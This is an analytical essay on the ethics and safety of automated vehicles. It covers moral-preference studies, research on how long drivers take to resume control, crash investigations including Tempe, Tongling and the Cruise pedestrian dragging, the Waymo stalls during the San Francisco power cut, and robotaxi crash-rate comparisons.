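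Across both stories, following the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points, a good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1, so a model that scored only outcomes would have missed most of what affected the ratings. In the school story, the philosophers rated an abusive parent who stopped at the light (4.7) about the same as a caring one who sped up (4.6).

The philosophers' own theories made no measurable difference. Those who leaned towards utilitarianism did not give outcomes more weight than the others did. This gives some support to the idea that people can agree on cases while disagreeing on principles. But only 37 participants leaned towards deontology, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The model explained about half of the variation in ratings of the school story, but only about 8% in the other story, in which a man drives his mother's cat to the vet.

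All the drivers in these stories were human. A car that used the model would have to judge people's intentions, but it often can't count the people in the next vehicle, so it could hardly tell a terrorist from a commuter. The agent component seems more useful for the car's own trip, because a passenger could tell the system that somebody on board needs a hospital. The other two components are closer to what planners already calculate.

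Augmented utilitarianism also combines several kinds of moral consideration. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, describe it as a weighted sum:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*A*₁(*x*)) + *w*₂*u*₂(*A*₂(*x*)) + …

where *x* is a situation, each *A* is an attribute such as physical harm or legality, *u* converts the attribute into a value, and *w* is its weight. This is much like a planner's cost function with the sign reversed. The difference lies in where the attributes and weights come from. A public body would choose people to represent society, ask them what matters and why, and repeat the process as values change.

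To find out which attributes belong in the formula, Gros and colleagues gave 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a campus, descriptions of traffic situations. The participants rated how relevant each attribute was, from 1 to 5. Some situations were matters of life and death, and others were ordinary driving:

| Attribute | Life-or-death situations | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.6 | 3.9 |
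| Psychological harm | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| A person's responsibility for the danger | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Arrival time | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Social status | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Legality and damage to the car clearly mattered more in ordinary driving than in dilemmas. Using the weights from dilemmas everywhere would therefore give the law too little weight in ordinary situations, such as driving behind a cyclist. Switching between two sets of weights would require someone to define when a situation becomes critical, and the car might change its behaviour abruptly at that point.

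About half of the participants thought the list of attributes was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. A website that offers only two pictures gives participants no way to point out such omissions. But a planner can't use the relevance scores directly as weights, because scores of 4.6 for physical harm and 2.0 for arrival time don't establish how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in risk.

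### The Ethical Decision Head

Engineers can train a network on people's comparisons, much as companies train chatbots, instead of asking people for weights. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. It can keep the car on course or swerve left or right. They wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each with 40 numbers, such as speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

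They labelled the correct action under two theories. The utilitarian label was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian label was always to stay on course. Separately, human raters compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. From these comparisons, a reward model learned to give each action a score *R*, using the assumption that

probability of preferring *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ))

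Training on the scenarios then adjusted the decision component to increase its reward. The learned score made up 70% of the reward and basic safety rules the other 30%.

The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues point out that a program ignoring its input would have done just as well, so they treat this result only as a check that the software worked. Calling the rule Kantian is also a crude reading of Kant, because the rule forbids all swerves and not just those that use one person to save another.

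The utilitarian version chose the labelled action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it directly on their own reward instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the network faithfully learned the ethics people practise.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. There were only two raters, both from a college population, and Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their preferences may have been peculiar to them. The errors also look partly like a technical failure. The trained network never swerved left, which was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have been right more often. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why the network never swerved left. And since the utilitarian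 label counted only pedestrians, a swerve that killed the passenger to save them would have matched it.

The experiment does support the narrower point that a network trained on people's comparisons may not follow the theory its designers had in mind, and that the designers may be unable to tell whether it has learned a real moral disagreement or noise. Two raters and 200 scenarios are too few to tell which.

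### Whether unavoidable-crash dilemmas matter

Most of this research starts from a choice about who dies, which some philosophers think is the wrong place to start. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that real vehicles face uncertain outcomes, and that trolley cases leave out the legal and moral responsibilities that apply to real decisions. Johannes Himmelreich argues that the important choices are mostly mundane, such as how to approach a crossing.

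Some evidence supports the objection about uncertainty. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. People may judge differently when they don't know. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes experiments by Meder and colleagues on judgements under risk and uncertainty, in which people favoured staying in the lane, more strongly for automated cars than for human drivers. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for staying on course. A programmer who applied its results to a swerve with an uncertain outcome might therefore choose an action that the same public would reject.

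The legal objection is also largely right about existing vehicles. When the load falls on the motorway, UN Regulation No. 157 already rules out a swerve that would hit the motorcyclist, whatever the public thinks about numbers of victims. But the objection doesn't apply to lawmakers, who have to decide how a car should protect its passengers and everyone else, and can't rely on the rules they are still drafting for the answer.

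The rarity of dilemmas matters for design because it affects how many of the dilemmas a car detects are real. In defence of dilemmas, Bonnefon and colleagues note that even unlikely events will happen with millions of cars on the road, and Awad and colleagues say that we need to agree on an answer however rare the cases are. Rarity doesn't make a choice right or wrong, and a car with no special rule still does something. But suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a real dilemma once in a billion kilometres and wrongly detects one once in 100 million. Ten of the 11 dilemmas it acted on would be false alarms. A rule of hitting one person to save ten would then mostly injure people for nothing, and braking in the lane might be safer even if the rule were right in principle.

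Geoff Keeling and other defenders reply, more convincingly, that idealised cases isolate principles. On a real road, the number of people at risk, their fault and the probability of injury all change together, so nobody can tell which of them affects a judgement. A dilemma changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Bonnefon and colleagues used this method to show that approval of the sacrifice rises with the number of people saved. Dilemmas can also expose what a formula implies. The trolley problem shows that the Munich planner's cost function would sacrifice one person to save five, which ordinary driving scenes might never have revealed.

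Dilemmas are useful for testing a principle or a formula, but they are a poor source of weights for a planner. Setting those weights also requires judgements about uncertain and ordinary situations. Although people have made 40 million choices in dilemmas, there is much less evidence about how they judge these other situations.

### Why a measured preference is not yet a justification

Even if researchers repeated the Moral Machine with perfect samples and realistic risks, and people still preferred to spare the young, Rule 9 of the German code would forbid a car to act on that preference. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public here, but warn of a strong backlash the first time an automated car kills children in a dilemma. That risk is a good reason to explain the ban in advance, but not to think the ban is wrong.

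*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) explains that preferences are facts about what people want, and that no number of them establishes a duty without a further principle, such as that a car should do whatever most people want. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a related criticism of using the website's data as a benchmark, because a car's agreement with the data would then count as evidence that it acts morally.

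Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare executives over homeless people, especially in countries with greater economic inequality. A car that followed local preferences would give poor people the least protection in the places where they were already worst off. Pooling opinions wouldn't remove this bias, because averaging cancels out only mistakes that point in different directions, not a prejudice that people share. *What should AI see?* (2022) likewise warns that following the majority can lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities, while following each region's intuitions leads towards moral relativism.

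The preference may also depend on how researchers ask. Social status came last in the ratings that Gros and colleagues collected, and they suspect that the Moral Machine's forced choice pushed people to pick somebody. Their participants were also younger and mostly European, which may explain part of the difference. Rhim and colleagues cite evidence that people get angry at vehicles that make prejudiced decisions, though some of the same people may well have chosen by age or status when a website asked them to.

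A defender can answer that every law rests on somebody's preferences, and that the public's are at least more legitimate than an engineer's. This is a fair argument for letting the public decide, but a survey lacks the safeguards of a vote on a law. Voters can hear from the people who would lose by the law, change their minds, and hold someone responsible for the result, and a constitution limits what they may do to a minority. Awad and colleagues themselves hope their data will lead governments to hold public consultations.

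Such consultations could use the reasons behind people's answers as well as the totals. Some people may want to spare a child because the child has lived less, and others because a child is less able to get out of the way. The Moral Machine can't distinguish these reasons. The first ranks one person's life above another's, which the German code forbids. The second could justify driving more slowly past a school, which doesn't require comparing one person's life with another's.

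## Can a person take over in time?

Handing a hard decision to a person makes sense only if the person can make it before the car reaches the hazard. Whether they can depends on what counts as taking over. Suppose a driver is reading on the motorway when the car signals the driver to take over. Putting both hands back on the wheel is mostly a physical movement. Becoming aware of the scene means finding out what is ahead and alongside, and how fast it is moving. Making a considered choice means comparing at least two possible actions and having a reason to prefer one. The driver might be holding the wheel before noticing a motorcyclist alongside, or might notice the motorcyclist but not have time to compare braking with swerving.

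### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, reviewing 100 articles. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a small turn of the steering wheel or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Other studies measure only until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Drivers make these earlier movements about as quickly in hard situations as in easy ones, perhaps because the movements are largely reflexes, so their timing is weak evidence of whether the driver has understood the scene.

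Across 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In data from four manufacturers, 1,143 takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds. Much of the research uses driving simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that times in real cars can differ substantially.

The averages also don't show that most drivers respond quickly while a few take much longer. If nine drivers out of ten took 2 seconds and the tenth took 9, the mean would be 2.7 seconds, but a system that allowed 5 seconds would still give one driver in ten too little time.

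Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that affect takeover time. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly after a mentally demanding task. The evidence on age is mixed. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites findings that phone calls, smartphone use and even talking to a passenger reduce awareness of the road. A well-designed takeover request can offset some of these effects. Combining a sound with a visual signal works better than either alone, telling drivers what to do speeds up their response, and describing the hazard improves their awareness.

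Sleep is a harder problem, because drowsiness dulls the senses and slows movement. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which the seat reclined to 45 degrees and some drivers were free to sleep. To hand over control, the system raised the seat, sounded a warning and gave drivers 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time, so the system would have to detect situations it can't handle from much further away than it does for a driver who is awake.

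### From seconds to metres

If a car keeps going at 130 km/h until the driver acts, these are the distances:

| Time allowed | Distance travelled | Distance left after an average takeover (2.72 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 72 m | None |
| 5 s | 181 m | 82 m |
| 10 s | 361 m | 263 m |

Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 82 metres to stop. With 5 seconds' notice, an average driver who only braked would therefore stop just short of a stationary obstacle. A driver who took half a second longer would hit it at about 60 km/h.

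Researchers often give drivers less time to take over than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally requires. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* allowed 5 seconds in its experiment, and *Highly automated driving* allowed 8. Researchers most often give distracted drivers 7 seconds. However, Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers had little awareness of the scene after 7 seconds, and another which found that 7 seconds might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

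The reviewed studies recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. In the studies that also reported takeover times, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time left another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. The total is 8.65 seconds, so the regulation's ten seconds looks reasonable for an average driver. It is too short for the slowest drivers, but if they don't respond, the car is supposed to stop safely without them.

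Giving everyone much more time would not necessarily help. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers get worse again when the time allowed is unnecessarily long. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In a study of 3, 4, 5 and 6-second buffers, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the study's chosen limit. But a flexible allowance is only useful if the car detects the problem early enough to offer it.

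Some cars give drivers almost no warning before they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars reached situations their steering could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. An average driver in the studies would have responded about two seconds after the car left the lane.

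### Awareness and choice after the takeover

Drivers with little time to take over respond sooner but tend to overreact, while those with more time drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. Researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, including sideways acceleration and the driver's workload. Even an indicator that seems clearly good can be misleading, because a driver may stay well clear of a collision by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable.

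A driver may handle the car well after a takeover without having made a considered choice. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* defines a takeover as searching the surroundings, forming a plan, selecting the best option and carrying it out. By that definition, takeover time measured only to the first movement of the wheel is too short, because a driver may start to steer before comparing any options. The research gives a fairly good estimate of when people start driving again, a rougher one of when they understand the scene, and very little evidence about when they can weigh one person's risk against another's.

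### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, relied on a person to handle emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a detailed timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 71 km/h at night on a lit road. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, which made her job closer to a Level 2 driver's than a Level 3 fallback user's.

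| Time before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drove normally | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | Changed the classification several times, ending with bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its path and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
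| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking, without an alert | Kept looking down |
| About 1 s | Continued the delay | Looked up |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually | Watched the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

By then the vehicle was about 35 centimetres from the pedestrian and still travelling at 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

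Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. If the system could still avoid the collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would only slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

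Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, ideal sensors and no action by the driver. In these simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of several contributing factors.

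About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She could therefore respond to a clear request, and her time was close to the average in the experiments. But if the system had alerted her as soon as it recognised the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds, which was too short at her earlier pace. She needed either a much earlier alert or a vehicle that braked by itself.

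The investigators describe her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Research in several industries has found that people are worse at spotting failures in systems that rarely fail, which fits the UNECE warning that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. These findings are a strong argument against relying on a person to notice an emergency, but a weaker one against Level 3 systems, whose users only have to respond to a request. Even so, a driver who rarely gets a request may also respond badly.

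Uber later removed the delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator in each vehicle. In Uber's simulation, the revised software classified the pedestrian correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash.

### Tongling, March 2025

At about 10:44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, in eastern China, killing three university students (Caixin, *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions*, 2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. Shen, a reporter for the news site Jiemian, writes that roadworks had closed part of the road and that the city set up a team to investigate. The details below come mainly from Xiaomi, which gave its data to the police and has an interest in how people interpret that data.

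The feature had been on for less than 20 minutes, and the car had already warned the driver that she was not holding the wheel (Fortune (2025)). The motoring site Carscoops published the last entries in Xiaomi's log. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to brake. One second later, the driver took control, steered left and pressed the brake to 31%. A second after that, she steered slightly right and pressed the brake to 38%. The last recorded speed before the car hit the barrier was 97 km/h.

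The driver took back control within about a second, much faster than the average in the experiments, but still too late. According to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), no more than three seconds passed between the warning and the collision, so the barrier was roughly 90 metres away when the warning came. A driver who took one second to respond and then braked at 8 m/s² would have needed 97 metres to stop. She would still have hit the barrier, but at about 40 km/h instead of 97 km/h. Even that would have required her to recognise within a second that she should brake as hard as possible.

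Xiaomi's separate emergency braking system did not help because it was not designed to react to barriers or traffic cones. TechNode also reports that Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. The roadworks were there before the car arrived, so a system with better maps or longer-range sensors might have given the driver that time.

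On 16 April, China's industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and barred them from advertising driver assistance as "smart" or "autonomous" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also required them to test such functions rigorously and explain their limits clearly (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*). Officials promised to enforce the rules on software updates more strictly, but Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* notes that these rules dated from February, before the crash.

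A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers data recording, user training and how the system communicates with the driver (Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving*, 2026). Work on it began in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, so the crash did not prompt this standard either. The standard will affect many drivers, because 70% of new passenger cars in China now have combined driver assistance.

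Better advertising and training may persuade people to watch the road, but they don't give a driver more time after a late warning, and they may not stop misuse. *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) describes an official inquiry into another fatal crash, in October 2025, in which a car on driver assistance hit the back of a lorry. The driver had taken both hands off the wheel within 40 seconds of switching the system on. The investigators blamed distracted driving and illegal parking.

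### What driver monitoring can repair

Driver monitoring can detect that a person has stopped watching and respond before anything goes wrong. Under the UNECE rules for Level 2 systems, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and must strengthen the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop itself no more than 10 seconds later. This sequence can take 18 seconds, during which a car going 130 km/h travels 650 metres.

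These limits might not have triggered a warning in time during the operator's last glance down in Tempe. It lasted about 5 seconds, so the warning could have come just as she looked up. But one of her earlier glances lasted 26.5 seconds and would have triggered a warning. The rules also require manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, and she had made many of those. Monitoring is therefore probably better at breaking a habit of inattention than at preventing a crash when a driver looks away at the wrong moment.

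Operator monitoring also has to work during the trip. Uber's test vehicles had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. In the recordings they did review over about ten months, they found 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. There is no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Monitoring the driver can also improve the timing of a takeover request. Liang and colleagues found that gaze direction and physical readiness to drive are well-tested predictors of takeover time. Heart rate and similar signals are less reliable. If monitoring shows that the driver is holding a phone, the system can issue the request earlier, provided it has already detected the problem that requires a takeover.

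Like the tests in Regulation No. 157, monitoring can't show that the driver has understood the scene. Under the UNECE rules, a glance back at the road lasting only a fifth of a second can count as renewed attention, although the manufacturer must require a longer one if the situation calls for it.

### When a handover leaves a real choice

A driver who gets 30 seconds' warning of roadworks can put down a book, look at the traffic, and decide whether to change lanes, slow down or take the next exit. The driver may have information the car lacks, such as that a passenger is unwell and would rather stop, and has time to act on it. The argument for human judgement works well here, and also for the car behind the cyclist, where no decision is needed within the next few seconds.

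In the last second or two before a crash, the driver can only react. A system that hands over then has still made an important decision, because it has used up the time in which the car could have braked. It also leaves the consequences to someone who can do little about them. Designers who want a person to make the hard choices in an emergency would have to give even the slowest drivers they expect enough time to take control, understand the scene and choose. If the car can't provide that time, its designers have to decide in advance what it will do.

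Data from ordinary owners who have used Level 3 cars for months, including how long the slowest 1% take to respond, would help show how much time is enough. If a fleet made a million takeover requests a year, that 1% would account for 10,000 of them, and the average response time would give almost no information about those cases.

The second is an experiment on whether drivers choose their response based on the scene. Researchers could give drivers different amounts of warning of the same obstacle, with and without a motorcyclist in the next lane. If drivers with 5 seconds' warning swerved just as often when the motorcyclist was there, they would not be taking the motorcyclist into account. The shortest warning at which the motorcyclist's presence clearly changed their behaviour would be a minimum for a meaningful handover. The researchers should also run every case with the car braking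 in its own lane without driver input, because a handover is worth the risk only if people do better than that.

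## Is stopping a safe default?

A Level 3 car that gets no response to its takeover request stops, and a driverless vehicle in Germany has to stop before it may propose breaking a traffic rule. Designers rely on stopping because a stationary car can't run into anybody and a stop gives a person time to look at the problem. But a stopped car still takes up part of the road, so the risk depends on where it stops. It endangers almost nobody at the kerb of a quiet street. Other drivers may run into the back of it if it stops just over the brow of a hill, and it can endanger people who aren't on the road if it blocks fire engines from leaving their station.

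### The Cruise crash of October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports on a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the robotaxi, commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. That evening, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both vehicles set off towards a crossing on the far side of the junction, and a pedestrian walked onto the crossing against her signal. She got clear of the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan.

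| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4.8 s before | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian pointed to a possible collision, which its software did not consider |
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h |
| 0.8 s before | She entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it, still far enough away for immediate braking to avoid her |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, and its system registered a side impact |
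| 0.2 s after | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.8 s after | The robotaxi stopped, then almost at once began to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s after | A spinning wheel triggered a fault mode that slowed the robotaxi to a halt |
| 8.8 s after | It came to rest, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi was right to stop at first, but it then tried to reach a minimal-risk condition at the roadside, and this second manoeuvre did much of the harm. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent found that the car moved again because the system did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had an inaccurate position for the car itself. The car's body hid her from its laser scanners. A side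 camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them. If the wheel had not been spinning, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

Pulling over after a collision usually reduces risk, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying in the lane carries a 0.1% chance of seriously injuring someone, and pulling over carries a 0.02% chance if nobody is under the car. If somebody is, pulling over is almost certain to injure them. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below about 0.08%, or one in 1,250. The chance is probably below that after a scrape along the side, but far above it after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. Because the car mistook the collision for a side impact, it applied the rule in a situation where pulling over was dangerous.

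The system also had to make this judgement when its sensors were least able to support it. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise's engineers to make the car clear the lane quickly.

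In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's records, Cruise said the software made cars pull out of traffic after certain collisions when they should have stayed where they were, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Koopman would go further and have the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

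### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis did wait for remote confirmation, and they blocked streets across San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, the car first requested confirmation from remote staff and stayed at the junction until they replied. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

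The check worked while few cars needed it. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its ride service at 5:55.

Such a queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can handle them. Suppose ten assistants each need a minute per request. If five requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 14 arrive, the queue grows by four a minute, so after half an hour it holds 120 cars and a new request waits 12 minutes. Waymo declined to disclose its actual ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a March 2026 hearing, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

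A company can plan its staffing around separate problems, such as one car at a confusing roadworks and another behind a delivery van. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, and each one that stops can create problems for others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also pointed out that no remote help would have reached the cars if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications.

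Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

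*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and others held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. had already had to move one of its cars. The city accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

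Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That description is fair but incomplete. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but a car that waits in a traffic lane whether the reply takes ten seconds or 40 minutes also has a design problem.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut but may not in an earthquake, another scenario San Francisco's emergency planners are considering, because the cars would then also need help with blocked roads and evacuation routes.

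### Emergency crews and conflicting instructions

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design can't do something it needs to do even when every part works. It said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases, called developers to meetings that month, and said it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not fix significant safety problems. The letter gives no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how common they are or whether human drivers do better.

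Some of these vehicles stopped where they shouldn't have, and others failed to stop. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active roadworks. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video had also shown one trying to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere. Programming cars to stop less readily would have made these failures to stop worse.

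Emergencies are especially hard for a driverless car when it gets conflicting instructions. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on, and a police officer in the junction beckons. The car has to stop for the light but also has to clear the way for the ambulance. A designer can rank the officer's directions above the signal, as traffic law generally does, and the car should then go. But the car still has to work out whom the officer is beckoning. If the gesture was meant for the next lane, the car may drive into crossing traffic that the officer has also waved through. If the car stays where it is, it holds up the ambulance, whereas on an open stretch of the same street the ambulance driver would want it to pull over and stop.

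When a robotaxi blocks San Francisco's firefighters, they try the following in order:

1. Walk up to the car and direct it with hand signals.
2. Talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
3. If the company can't move the car remotely, get it to release the controls and drive the car away themselves.

Each step takes somebody away from the emergency. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that federal performance standards should test for such situations. Manufacturers would have to show when their vehicles act alone, when they slow down or stop, and who can override them.

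California has tried to reduce the need for cars to interpret gestures. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to respond to emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and allow local officials to send electronic orders to clear an area. A car can read such an order more reliably than a wave of the hand, but it must still be able to leave. During the power cut, the city sent two messages telling companies to avoid the area around the burning building. Six minutes after the second message, dispatchers were asking Waymo to remove a car that was blocking the street.

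### What crash rates leave out

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that these incidents matter less than the crashes the cars avoid. The best independent evidence is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

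The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing only for chance. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement. During the years studied, companies had to report even minor damage, so the researchers decided from each description whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag went off, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and left. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

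Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often stopped in moving traffic without good reason, one would expect them to be rear-ended more often. This is some evidence that their stops don't often cause rear-end crashes, though it rests on only part of a small sample.

But the study counts only crashes, so it would have left out the blocked ambulance and the 40-minute delay in San Francisco even if it had covered 2025. The measure also takes little account of what a car does after a collision. The Cruise crash would count once whether the car had stayed still or dragged the pedestrian down the street. An average over millions of miles also hides the difference between 800 cars that each stop once on different days and 800 that stop on the same evening, when the emergency services are busiest.

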